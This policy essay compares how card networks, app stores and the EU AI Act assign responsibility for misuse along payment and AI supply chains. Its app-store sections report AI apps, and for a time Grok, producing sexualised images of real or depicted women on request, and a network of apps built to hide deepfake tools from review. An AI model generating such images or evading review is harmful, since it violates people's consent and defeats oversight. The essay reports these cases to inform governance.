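### From the network to the shop

Suppose someone buys a sewing pattern by card from a small online shop. The shop is the "merchant". Its bank, the "acquirer", sends the sale into the card network and pays the shop, while the cardholder's bank, the "issuer", supplies the money. Small shops often sign up with a payment facilitator, a company such as Stripe or Square that handles card payments for many merchants under an acquirer's sponsorship. The network's rules must then pass from the acquirer to the facilitator to the merchant.

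*Mastercard Rules* (Mastercard, 2026) holds the acquirer responsible for every merchant, including those that came through a facilitator. The acquirer must also put the substance of the main rules into each merchant's contract, and it remains responsible even if it leaves them out.

A merchant that signs with a facilitator must also acknowledge Mastercard's right to enforce any of its rules. OpenAI doesn't require developers to include either kind of clause in their terms with end users.

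Mastercard also limits the length of the chain. One facilitator can't work under another. A merchant with more than $10 million a year in Mastercard sales must sign with an acquirer directly, with exceptions for schools, hospitals and some others, and for facilitators under closer supervision. Online marketplaces, which add one more link, must verify who their sellers are, sign a contract with each, and accept liability for what the sellers do. A similar rule would have required the marketing company in the phishing example to check its user's false name.

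### Checks before the first sale

Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) lists what an acquirer or facilitator must do before it accepts a merchant. It must identify the business and its main owners, verify the information they give, and check a shared list of terminated merchants. Its file on the merchant may include bank statements, photographs of the premises and proof that the merchant's suppliers are real. If Mastercard finds poor screening and the acquirer doesn't fix it within 30 days, Mastercard can charge the acquirer up to $100,000 for each further 30 days, up to a limit of $500,000 in 12 months.

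Acquirers must register online sellers of adult content, gambling, medicines, tobacco and certain other products with Mastercard, at $500 a year per seller. An acquirer that doesn't register a seller can owe up to $10,000, plus monthly charges if it ignores a reminder.

### Disputes and fraud reports

Much of a network's evidence comes from cardholders. If a customer doesn't recognise a payment or never receives the goods, the issuer can dispute the sale and take the money back, which is called a chargeback. Issuers also report fraud.

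Under the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP), Visa adds up a month's fraud reports and disputes and divides the total by the number of settled transactions, counting only sales where the card wasn't physically present (Visa, 2025). A sale on a stolen card can therefore count twice, once as a fraud report and once as a dispute.

The Visa thresholds below apply in the United States, Canada, Europe and Asia-Pacific. The fees come from *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a guide by the payment company Checkout.com, and the Mastercard thresholds come from TabaPay's *Network Monitoring Programs*.

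| Category | Monthly threshold | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Visa: acquirer "Above Standard" | 0.5% and 1,500 reports or disputes | $4 for each |
| Visa: acquirer "Excessive" | 0.7% and 1,500 reports or disputes | $8 for each, at merchants with a ratio of 0.5% or more |
| Visa: merchant "Excessive" | 1.5% and 1,500 reports or disputes | $8 for each |
| Mastercard: "Excessive Chargeback Merchant" | 1.5% and 100 chargebacks | Depends on months over the threshold |
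| Mastercard: "High Excessive Chargeback Merchant" | 3% and 300 chargebacks | Depends on months over the threshold |

Visa applies the merchant threshold only if the acquirer's whole portfolio is within the limits for acquirers. It normally forgives a merchant's first breach in 12 months. A shop with 100,000 online Visa sales, 1,000 fraud reports and 900 disputes has a ratio of 1.9%, so a repeat breach would cost it $15,200. The same shop would have passed in March 2026, because Visa did not lower the merchant threshold from 2.2% until 1 April.

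According to ChargebackHelp's *Mastercard GMAP Compliance for Merchant Portfolios*, Mastercard is turning its acquirer chargeback programme into a revised Global Merchant Audit Program, with new categories such as "High Dispute Merchant". The thresholds may change too.

Requiring both a share and a count is a sensible way to treat large and small businesses fairly. Under Visa's merchant test, the hypothetical homework app would pass because so little of its traffic is flagged, while the scam-writing app would exceed both limits within a month. A merchant can try to evade such a test by spreading its sales over several accounts to keep each below the minimum count, but Mastercard forbids acquirers from supporting this.

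Disputes reveal little about illegal sales that satisfy the buyer, because someone who receives the illegal image they bought is unlikely to complain to a bank. For these cases, Mastercard has a separate programme, Business Risk Assessment and Mitigation (BRAM), which relies on its own investigations and on tips from police, copyright owners and the public. The acquirer normally has five business days, or two if the case came from a government body, to send Mastercard the merchant's application, contract and sales figures, along with a plan to fix the problem.

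Equifax's *Beyond Compliance* (2026) reports that acquirers must investigate suspected scams within 72 hours. The rule began on 24 July, according to Corepay's *Mastercard's New Scam Merchant Rules in 2026*.

### How a fine reaches the merchant

Suppose a merchant tells its facilitator that it sells phone wallpapers, then starts selling AI-generated nude images of real people. Mastercard bans this under Rule 5.12.7, which covers illegal sales and anything else Mastercard thinks may damage its brand. The rule mentions images made with AI and unauthorised synthetic depictions of real people.

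A woman finds herself in one of the pictures and complains to Mastercard, which opens a case and notifies the acquirer. The usual penalty is $200,000. If the acquirer has clear evidence that the sales began less than 80 days earlier, Mastercard can charge $2,500 a day instead. In this case the sales began 40 days ago, so the penalty is $100,000.

Mastercard may then reduce that sum, depending on how well the acquirer was watching.

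| What happened | Acquirer follows Mastercard's monitoring programme | Acquirer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The acquirer found the sales and stopped them before Mastercard noticed | $0 | $0 |
| Mastercard found them, and they stopped within two business days | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| Mastercard found them, and they continued for longer | $100,000 | $100,000 |

To join the monitoring programme, an acquirer hires an approved company to check its merchants' websites, including members-only areas. If this acquirer hadn't joined but stopped the sales the next day, it would owe $75,000.

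Mastercard's claim is against the acquirer, and private contracts determine who bears the charge after that. The acquirer bills the facilitator, which bills the merchant. The facilitator has held back $6,000 of the merchant's takings, but the merchant has disappeared. Unless the facilitator can find the merchant, it loses $69,000. Visa also charges the acquirer, which may pass the fees on to the merchants whose activity raised its ratio, according to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*.

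The full reduction for acquirers that find a violation first is probably the most useful part for AI companies to copy. Anthropic has not published any promise of leniency for developers that report their own users' violations to it.

### The list of terminated merchants

Mastercard's shared list, called MATCH Pro, is meant to stop a merchant that loses one acquirer from quietly signing up with another. Under rules Mastercard published in February 2025, an acquirer that parts with a merchant must add the merchant to the list within five calendar days if the acquirer believes one of the specified reasons applies, no matter which side ended the relationship. These reasons include illegal transactions, identity theft, insolvency and excessive chargebacks. Chargebacks count as excessive if they exceed 1.5% over the previous three months and total at least $5,000.

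The list covers owners as well as businesses, so an owner who registers a new company will often still show up. An acquirer can search by company name, address, website, telephone number or owner, and the system also finds names that sound alike, such as "Lee" and "Leigh". If another acquirer lists the merchant within a year of the search, the system raises an alert. Records stay on the list for five years.

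Acquirers may still accept a listed merchant, but they have little reason to when they could owe $200,000 for that merchant's next violation. Getting off the list early is difficult. Mastercard may remove a merchant if the acquirer that added it admits a mistake, or if the merchant was listed for poor data security and has since fixed it. A merchant can also dispute the listing by writing to that acquirer, which must respond within 30 days but doesn't have to agree.

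Merchants can find out who listed them because, as the payments consultant Musante (2025) reports, the acquirer must now disclose its identification number and its reason for the listing. Some listings are mistaken, and The Green Sheet (2025), a trade magazine, notes that these mistakes can damage a merchant's viability. A listing for identity theft may name an innocent person whose details a criminal used to open the account.

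### Adult content and the claims against Visa

In December 2020, *The New York Times* published a column about videos of child sexual abuse and rape on Pornhub. Within a week, Mastercard and Visa blocked the use of their cards on the site. Pornhub, which had changed much less in response to years of criticism, then removed millions of videos uploaded by unverified users.

Mastercard introduced stricter rules for adult sites the following year. The 2025 version requires sites to verify each uploader's age and identity with a government document. Uploaders must have written consent from everyone in a video, and the site must review all content before publishing it. Anyone shown in a video can ask for its removal. If the site thinks the person validly consented, a neutral body decides at the site's expense. The site must also send its acquirer monthly reports of flagged content. On request,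 the acquirer must give Mastercard a temporary login to view content behind the paywall.

Serena Fleites was the lead plaintiff in *Fleites v. MindGeek*, a lawsuit against Visa and Pornhub's owner, MindGeek. She said that a boyfriend had pressured her into making a sexual video when she was 13, and that it ended up on Pornhub. She alleged that Visa knew MindGeek was making money from such videos and kept processing its payments. Visa replied that it only ran a payment network and didn't control what MindGeek published.

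In July 2022 Judge Cormac Carney ruled that plaintiffs could pursue a claim that Visa had conspired with MindGeek to benefit from child sex trafficking. He reasoned that they weren't asking Visa to inspect billions of payments, only to stop serving a company it allegedly knew was breaking the law. The ruling didn't decide whether the allegations were true, but in August Visa and Mastercard suspended payments to MindGeek's advertising business, which suggests the prospect of liability mattered even before a trial.

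### Who ordered the games off Steam and itch.io?

In July 2025 the game store Steam removed many adult games, and a smaller store, itch.io, hid all its adult content from search. Everyone involved gave a different account of who was responsible.

Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had asked payment companies to act against games about rape and incest. It said it went to them because Steam had ignored its complaints. Valve, which owns Steam, said its payment processors had warned that some games might break the rules of card networks and banks. Itch.io also blamed pressure from its processors, and said it had to act too quickly to warn game developers. Stripe, one of those processors, cited restrictions from its banking partners.

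Mastercard denied having evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and said it allowed all lawful purchases. Visa said it didn't make moral judgments about legal purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly. According to Valve, Mastercard had spoken to the processors and their banks, which rejected Steam's policy of selling legal games and cited Rule 5.12.7.

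These accounts may be compatible. Mastercard doesn't need to name any game if its rule lets it fine an acquirer for anything it thinks harms the brand. An acquirer earns little from a few controversial games and could lose $200,000, so it will tend to refuse anything doubtful. Mastercard's claim to allow all lawful purchases is still hard to reconcile with its rulebook, which lists "patently offensive" products without serious artistic value as a violation of the rule separate from illegal sales.

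Itch.io initially hid thousands of works that nobody had complained about. It later restored free adult games to its search results, which makes sense if payments were the problem.

### Civitai loses card payments

Civitai is a website where people share AI image models and the pictures they make with them. In May 2025 its card processor stopped serving it. Civitai said the processor was uncomfortable with AI-generated explicit content, even where it was legal and moderated. Civitai had already tightened its rules in April to satisfy payment companies, and in May it banned all models and images depicting real people. It also turned to other payment methods, such as cryptocurrency.

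Many models on Civitai are versions of open-weight models, whose makers have little besides a licence to control how they are used. Payment companies couldn't control downloaded copies either, but they could threaten the income of a site that distributed the models. Their pressure seems to have changed Civitai's rules faster than the licences did, though it couldn't affect sites that don't need card payments.

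### Lawful sellers and the lack of an appeal

Critics object that a few private companies can suppress lawful trade without a hearing. In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that Mastercard's adult-content rules harmed people doing legal sex work. Game developers made a similar objection in 2025.

The appeals process supports the critics' argument. An acquirer has 30 days to ask Mastercard to review a penalty, for a fee of up to $500. The official in charge may decline to act, and any decision is final. Merchants have no right to request a review. On Steam, a game's developer is even further removed from the process, because the developer has a contract only with Valve, which may itself deal with a processor rather than a bank.

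Defenders of the networks reply that companies shouldn't have to help sell products they find abhorrent, especially when a court may hold them liable. They can also point out that people in Fleites's position had no contract with Pornhub and little power over it, but Mastercard's rules now let them demand removal even if no prosecutor acts. And a merchant that one bank rejects can try another.

The reply is convincing for videos of real people who didn't consent, but less so for legal games with invented characters, where no depicted person needs protection. Merchants also gain little by changing banks, because every acquirer on the network has to apply the same rules and most online shops can't afford to refuse both Visa and Mastercard. Networks could answer much of the criticism by publishing narrower rules and letting merchants appeal directly.

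### Comparison with AI providers

| | Card payments | AI models sold through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Who vets the business? | Acquirer or facilitator, including its owners | Model provider or intermediary, often with little more than an email address and a payment card |
| Who sees a violation? | Network sees payments and disputes; acquirer also checks websites | Whoever runs the model sees the text; the developer knows the user and product |
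| Who pays? | Acquirer, which tries to recover the money from the merchant | Usually nobody pays a fine; the developer may lose access or owe an indemnity |
| Can a banned business go elsewhere? | With difficulty, because acquirers share a list | Often, through another provider or an open-weight model |
| Who can appeal? | The acquirer | Usually the developer, with few guarantees |

An acquirer is a good target for fines because it has money and a licence to protect, and it handles the merchant's takings. Many AI developers are start-ups with little to lose. Fines would also have to be large to change their behaviour. The hypothetical toymaker that can switch models in a few days expects to lose $8,000 a year by ignoring abuse. Adding a $200,000 fine, with the same 10% chance of being caught, would raise the expected loss to $28,000, which is still less than the $40,000 cost of proper safeguards.

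Cloud platforms look more like acquirers, because Amazon could afford a fine and spread the cost of monitoring over thousands of customers. If Anthropic had the bargaining power to charge Amazon for violations on Bedrock, Amazon would check developers more carefully. It would probably also drop some lawful but controversial ones, as the banks seem to have done with Steam's games. OpenAI's new rule that some intermediaries need approval is a small step toward the card networks' system, since Mastercard also requires acquirers to register their facilitators.

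Model providers would find it harder to adopt a shared list of banned developers. All Mastercard acquirers apply Mastercard's rules, so a listing means roughly the same thing to each of them. Model providers have different rules. Google bans products for children that OpenAI allows, so a toymaker banned by Google may have done nothing that OpenAI forbids. Competitors that agreed to refuse the same customers could also face antitrust claims. A list limited to serious conduct that every provider bans, such as fraud or child sexual abuse, would avoid much of this difficulty, but it would still need a better way to correct mistakes than MATCH Pro has.

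### Seeing the payment but not the goods

A card network knows each payment's amount and the merchant's name and category. When a merchant sells through a payment facilitator, Mastercard requires the payment message to name both companies, so it can tell merchants apart without an optional code like OpenAI's safety identifier. But the network can't tell from a $20 payment for "digital goods" whether the buyer received a game or an illegal image. Some merchants exploit this by putting one business's sales through another's account, known as "transaction laundering". To find out what is for sale, somebody has to visit the website or buy something.

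A model provider has nearly the opposite problem, because it often has the exact text of a phishing email but doesn't know what the user did with it. Visiting the app wouldn't reveal this, since a legitimate marketing app can have a dishonest user.

Card networks often learn how a sale turned out, because a cheated customer wants the money back. A phishing victim may call the bank, but is unlikely to contact the company whose model wrote the email. Banks could send model providers copies of the phishing emails their customers report. A provider could then search its stored answers for the same text and find the account that requested it, unless zero data retention left it nothing to search.

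## How app stores police apps

Apple and Google review phone apps before offering them to the public, as OpenAI did with its developers' applications until 2022. Many AI products are phone apps, so a developer often has to meet a store's rules as well as a model provider's. The stores deal with developers directly, whereas a card network has to go through a bank. But Apple and Google don't normally see what people type into other developers' apps.

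### From registration to appeal

Suppose the tutoring company wants to offer an iPhone app. It joins Apple's developer programme, describes the app, answers questions about its content and submits it. According to Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, experts review every app and software scans each one for malware. The company must give reviewers a working login and keep the tutor's servers running. It must also describe each new feature specifically and may not include hidden ones.

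The content rules leave reviewers a lot of discretion. Apple bans pornography and anything "just plain creepy", and explains the limit by quoting a Supreme Court justice's "I'll know it when I see it". In the Apple forum post *I would like advice on how to address Guideline 1.1*, a developer asked for help after Apple rejected an app that used AI to show people in different outfits. The developer said the app told users to upload only photos of themselves, but Apple's reviewers objected to the outfit simulation itself.

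Apple calculates an app's age rating from the developer's answers to a questionnaire, according to Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions*. 9to5Mac reports that developers must include the output of their AI assistants and chatbots when they estimate how often sensitive content appears. This is hard to estimate for a chatbot because it depends on what users ask.

If Apple finds forbidden user content in a published app, it asks the developer to remove the content and submit a plan to improve. Apple may take the app down until it improves. For serious or repeated violations, Apple can remove the app immediately and expel the developer. Apple added this wording in June 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026).

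Apple has an App Review Board that hears developers' cases. The developer of PhotoMagic, an AI photo editor, described one in *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*. In January 2026 Apple accused the developer of repeatedly breaking the rules to evade review. The developer's own audit found risky templates that users had uploaded, such as ones for pictures of people kissing or hugging. The board isn't independent of Apple, but small merchants have no comparable right to ask Mastercard for a review.

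Developers can partly avoid these rules. In the EU and Japan, they can offer iPhone apps through other marketplaces, and Apple checks those apps against a shorter list of rules, which includes the ban on hidden features but not the ban on pornography. Developers can also build a website instead of an app, as Apple suggests.

### Rules on AI output and outside models

Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy covers chatbots and apps that generate images or video. Developers must prevent these apps from producing content that Google restricts, such as material that facilitates child abuse. They must also let users report offensive output without leaving the app.

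A reviewer can check in seconds whether an app has a report button, but the button does little to stop apps that turn photos of people into fake nudes. The user who asked for the picture is unlikely to report it, and the person shown may not know the app exists. Card networks have the same problem with illegal sales, because a satisfied buyer is unlikely to complain.

Google has a separate rule against apps that claim to undress people, even as a prank. According to *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), Apple relied on its general bans until October 2026, when it explicitly prohibited such apps, including ones disguised as ordinary photo editors. Sherman, who campaigns for legal action against the stores, notes that Apple's older rules already prohibited these apps.

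Both stores also regulate what an app sends to an outside model. Storyboard18's *Apple tightens App review rules on AI data sharing* (2025) reports that since November 2025 Apple has required developers to disclose when they share personal data with "third-party AI" and to get explicit permission first. A rejection message quoted in *iOS App Review* on Apple's developer forum requires the app to specify what data it will send and who will receive it.

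Google's rule is looser. Under its *User Data* policy, developers remain responsible for how outside AI services handle personal data from their apps. They must show a prominent notice and get the user's consent if the user might not reasonably expect the data to be shared. A developer could argue that anyone who opens an AI tutor expects it to send questions to an AI company.

Apple's rule partly fills a gap in the model providers' own policies. Anthropic lets a developer run a Claude-based chatbot without naming Anthropic or Claude, but if an iPhone app sends personal data to Anthropic, Apple requires the developer to tell users that Anthropic receives it. Apple's Kids Category has a stricter rule: apps may not send third parties information that identifies a child. If the tutoring company listed its app there, it would have to remove names from questions before sending them to the model.

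### Apps that undress people in photos

In 2026, the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), a research group, twice tested how well the stores enforced their rules. For its January report, *Broken Promises*, TTP searched both stores for words like "nudify" and "undress" and tried dozens of the top results. It also tested apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC had compiled.

The researchers used AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. They uploaded a picture of a clothed woman and asked the app to undress her, or told a face-swapping app to put her face on a naked body. They used only free features. Where an app had none, they looked at the templates on its home screen.

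Researchers found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could show a woman naked or in minimal clothing, such as a bikini. Some did so when asked directly. For example, DreamFace, a video app with more than 10 million downloads, accepted a request to show a woman taking her top off and dancing. Google Play rated the app suitable for ages 13 and up, and Apple rated it for ages 9 and up.

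The April report, the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, examined whether the stores were leading people to these apps. Using new accounts, the group searched for seven terms and tested the top ten results for each, including advertisements. About 40% of the apps it found in each store could depict women nude or in scanty clothing.

| | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play apps that could undress people | 55 | 20 of the 49 in search results |
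| Apple apps that could undress people | 47 | 18 of the 46 in search results |
| Lifetime downloads | More than 705 million | 483 million |
| Lifetime revenue | $117 million | More than $122 million |
| Removed by Google | 31 | 7 |
| Removed by Apple | 28, or 27 by TTP's count | 15 |

TTP's January download total covers every app it identified then, and its April total covers those that turned up in its new searches. That is why the April total can be lower even though lifetime downloads can't fall. Some apps, including DreamFace, appear in both reports, so adding the totals would count their downloads twice. TTP later described its January result as more than 100 apps, but it found 64 different apps, 38 of which were in both stores and were counted twice.

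The download figures are a poor measure of how often people used these apps to undress someone, because many of the apps are general photo or video editors and the figures include all of their downloads. TTP's standard also seems to be stricter than Google's. A lawyer for Reface, an app with templates for bikinis and *Playboy* covers, said that Google had investigated the app after the January report and found that it complied fully.

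The stores' search suggestions and advertising are harder to excuse. When the researchers typed "AI NS", Apple's store suggested "image to video ai nsfw", a search that led to several undressing apps. Apple's suggestions led to nine such apps, and Google's to two. The top result in three Apple searches was an advertisement for an undressing app. Google showed a row of sponsored apps, including one with a template called "AI remove clothes". Apple sells and places all the advertising in its store, so it had a second chance to catch those apps after reviewing them.

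Public pressure changed some apps. When TTP retested DreamFace and two others from the January report, the apps refused to show women naked but still showed them in bikinis. One of the three, Collart, said it was adding OpenAI's moderation tool to check users' requests. The tool, which the model provider offers for free, helped the developer satisfy an app store.

### Grok stays in the stores

In January 2026, users of the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to alter images of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Three US senators and a coalition of advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Apple threatened to remove Grok, according to MacRumors, but both apps were still in both stores when TTP published its first report. When TTP searched Apple's store for "nudify", Grok was the first result below an advertisement.

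By April the Grok app refused TTP's requests to undress women, so TTP left it out of its count. Apple's threat may have contributed to this change, but regulators in Britain, the EU and California were also investigating, and X had promised changes. According to Sherman, both stores still offered Grok in December. A threat may do more good than a removal if the developer responds to it. Still, Apple removed more than two dozen smaller apps after TTP's January report, and Grok's size very likely affected how Apple treated it.

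Fixing Grok wasn't enough, because a lesser-known iPhone app, Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat, also used xAI's model. The app warned TTP's researchers that xAI might process their images, then showed a woman topless when they asked. Its developer, Masaki Matsushita, told TTP, "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". Matsushita then tightened the moderation settings, renamed the app and raised its age rating from 16+ to 18+, but kept using Grok.

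xAI's technology blocked requests to undress people in images in one app but fulfilled them in another. Apple could see the second app's name and description, and xAI could see the requests unless it had agreed not to look at them. xAI could also have blocked such images for every developer. Apparently neither company acted until TTP asked about the app.

### The stores' share of the money

Apple and Google take up to 30% of what users pay inside apps and sell advertising to app developers. Campaign for Accountability, the non-profit that runs TTP, suggests in its *TTP Report* (2026) that this income may explain why the stores haven't been more vigilant. In May a coalition of 55 groups, including EPIC (2026), called on state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies, which it accused of "driving and profiting from the deepfake abuse epidemic".

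Apple declined to comment to TTP on the April findings. Google's spokesman said the company investigates and takes action when people report violations, and had suspended many of the apps. He added that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the age ratings on Google Play. Neither company told TTP what it does with money it has earned from apps that break its rules.

The sums in the first two reports are too small to be a convincing motive. If users paid $122 million and the stores took the full 30%, the two stores shared about $37 million over the lifetime of all those apps. Both companies take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It seems more likely that they didn't want to pay for more thorough testing, or to reject thousands of ordinary photo editors that someone could misuse.

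App stores have a stronger financial reason to be patient with large apps. Sherman cites a later TTP investigation that put Apple and Google's combined revenue from undressing apps at $3.9 billion. Sherman gives Grok as an example of such an app, so the figure probably includes income from popular general-purpose products and can't be compared with the $122 million. A store could dispel doubts about its motives by refunding its commission whenever it removes an app for breaking the rules.

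### Stores run by model providers

OpenAI also has its own store of custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions, for instance to tutor students in chemistry. OpenAI now offers other companies' apps inside ChatGPT, and Anthropic has a directory of outside software that Claude can use.

OpenAI has much more power over a custom GPT than Apple has over an iPhone app. OpenAI runs the model, so it can read the GPT's instructions and, in general, the conversations. Users have ChatGPT accounts, so they have accepted OpenAI's terms directly. If someone misuses a custom GPT, OpenAI can close that person's account without punishing whoever made the GPT.

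Custom GPTs that conflicted with OpenAI's rules still got into the GPT Store. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) lists virtual girlfriends, copyright infringement and academic fraud among the store's problems, and notes that they bear directly on OpenAI's usage policies. A GPT that offers to write students' essays is easy to find because its maker has to advertise what it does. OpenAI's greater access to data didn't help if it failed to act on what the store's pages showed.

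Some custom GPTs also have "Actions", which connect them to outside services. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 119,274 custom GPTs and 4,592 Actions. Nearly half the Actions collected at least five kinds of data, and a fifth collected more than ten. Several asked for passwords, which OpenAI explicitly forbids. The researchers used a language model to compare each Action's data collection with its privacy policy, and found that only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed what they collected.

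OpenAI could have caught the requests for passwords by reading the technical description that each Action requires. Once an Action sends a password to another company's server, OpenAI can't see what that company does with it, which puts OpenAI in much the same position as Apple. These findings are from 2024, and OpenAI may have improved its checks since.

### What review catches and what it misses

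Review before publication works best on the parts of an app that look the same to every user. A reviewer can read the app's name and description, check that it asks permission before sending data to an AI company, and look through its templates for any like "AI remove clothes."

An app that does whatever its users ask is much harder to judge. Suppose a photo editor's filter fails once in every 200 attempts to undress someone. A reviewer who makes 20 attempts has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure. If 100,000 users then make one attempt each, the app produces about 500 abusive images. A reviewer who tests a chatbot for five minutes would also miss a filter that becomes less reliable as the conversation goes on, as happened with some AI toys.

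Many of the apps in TTP's reports, though, undressed a woman on the first plain request, so a reviewer could have caught them with one test photo and a one-sentence prompt. WonderSnap's iPhone version refused to show a woman topless, but its Google Play version complied. The developer evidently could block the request but did so in only one store.

An app can also change after the review. The model usually runs on a server, so a developer may be able to replace it or loosen its filter without submitting a new version to the store. Apple requires developers to describe such changes, but dishonest developers won't. In November 2026 Apple removed 19 apps that hid deepfake tools behind ordinary features, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). They belonged to a network designed to evade review, and Sherman puts its size at more than 400 apps.

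Outsiders also prompted the other removals that became public in 2026. In July San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple remove eight apps and Google five (TechSpot, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*, 2026), and Apple took several down (Pal, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, 2026). In November Apple withdrew Talkie, a chatbot app with 11 million monthly users, after reports that its characters had sent sexual messages to children (Sorace, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*, 2026). Seven months earlier, TTP had found Google Play advertising Talkie, which was rated 13 and up, to people who searched for "AI NSFW". These cases make app review look worse than it is, because the public rarely hears about apps that stores reject.

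The stores could copy TTP's method and test published AI apps at random, using ordinary accounts that developers can't recognise. They could also use their search records. If many people install a photo editor straight after searching for "undress", the store has a good reason to test that editor again. To learn what those people asked the app to do, the store would need help from the developer or the model provider, and neither store's published rules on AI require a model provider to tell it anything.

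## What the EU AI Act assigns to each party

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies along the chain to share some information and gives most of them legal duties of their own, but it doesn't require anyone to enforce a private usage policy. A model provider must tell developers its usage policy. The makers of the most advanced models must also control certain dangers, and enforcing the policy is one way to do that.

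The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI, banned tools that undress people in pictures, and gave the EU's own regulator more power (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

### The chain in the Act's terms

The Act distinguishes models from systems. Claude is a general-purpose AI model because it can do many kinds of task and other companies can build it into their products. The tutoring app is an AI system because it is a finished product with its own instructions, filters and screens. Whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the EU market under its own name is the AI Act provider of that product, even if it is a company in California. SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* defines an AI Act deployer as whoever uses a system under their own authority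 for anything other than personal, non-professional activity.

| Party | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | AI Act provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, including its usage policy; control systemic risks if the model is among the most advanced |
| Tutoring company | AI Act provider of a system | Make sure users know they are talking to an AI; meet much stricter rules if the system is high-risk |
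| School | AI Act deployer | Follow the instructions and oversee the system, if it is high-risk |
| Student | None | None |

The Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, according to the marked-up copy of the text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). Whether this exemption covers the phishing user is unclear, since writing scam emails for money is hardly a personal activity. Fraud law is much more likely to be used against that user.

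A system's purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. An AI tutor that explains fractions on request is probably not high-risk, but software that marks exams is.

### What model providers have to document

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to prepare two sets of documents. One is for regulators, who can request it, and covers topics including training and energy use. The other is for companies that want to build the model into their own systems. Annexes XI and XII list the contents of the two sets, and both include the acceptable use policy. According to the European Commission, the model provider must give developers the second set without being asked and keep it up to date.

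This makes the usage policy part of a document the law requires. If a model provider left developers to guess which of several overlapping policies applied, a regulator could call its documentation inadequate. But Article 53 doesn't prescribe what a policy must forbid, so a short policy would satisfy it as well as a long one. It also doesn't require the tutoring company to pass the rules on to the school, or to tell the model provider about a student who breaks them.

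Companies that release a model under a free and open-source licence need not prepare either set, unless the model carries systemic risk. The licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model, so a company that adds a long list of forbidden uses could lose the exemption.

### Extra duties for the most advanced models

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean dangers that come with the most advanced models and could significantly affect the whole EU market. It presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a hundred times the level at which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose.

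Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Some of those risks arise from how people use the model, so the provider has to give some attention to its customers and their users.

A company can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025. The Code's safety chapter concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Its suggested measures include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse, and limiting API access to vetted users. It also suggests collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions as one way to monitor the model after release. This comes close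 to recommending that companies enforce a usage policy, but it is only one of the listed examples.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't follow the Code have to show the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

The Code's main risks don't cover most of what usage policies forbid. They clearly include someone using a model to design a pathogen, but they don't include a student writing abuse about a classmate or, almost certainly, a single small phishing campaign.

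### Instructions for use and disclosure

Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system, as an AI Act deployer, must follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and generally keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and warn both the AI Act provider and the regulator.

The duty to follow instructions can give a private rule legal force. Suppose an exam-marking product runs on Claude, and its developer copies Anthropic's requirement of human review into the instructions. A school that lets the software fail students without review would then break the law as well as its contract. The rule gains this force only if the developer copies it, and Article 26 will not apply to such products until December 2027.

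Article 50 covers many more products. Since 2 August 2026, it has required companies that offer a chatbot in the EU to design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Developers therefore have this duty even if the model provider's policy doesn't require it.

Systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Products on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to do this. The other transparency duties were not delayed, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A small developer that uses another company's image model will probably depend on that company to add the marks.

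### The ban on undressing tools

Article 5 bans some practices outright. Since February 2025, it has prohibited most software that infers the emotions of students or employees. A ban on undressing tools took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers realistic intimate or sexual images, video and audio of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The ban on undressing tools followed the global outcry over Grok, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*.

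A company may not put a system on the EU market whose purpose is to make such material. The ban also covers a general photo editor if its maker lacks adequate safeguards and users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such pictures from it without much technical work. A deployer under the AI Act breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material, so producing a nude image by accident is not a violation.

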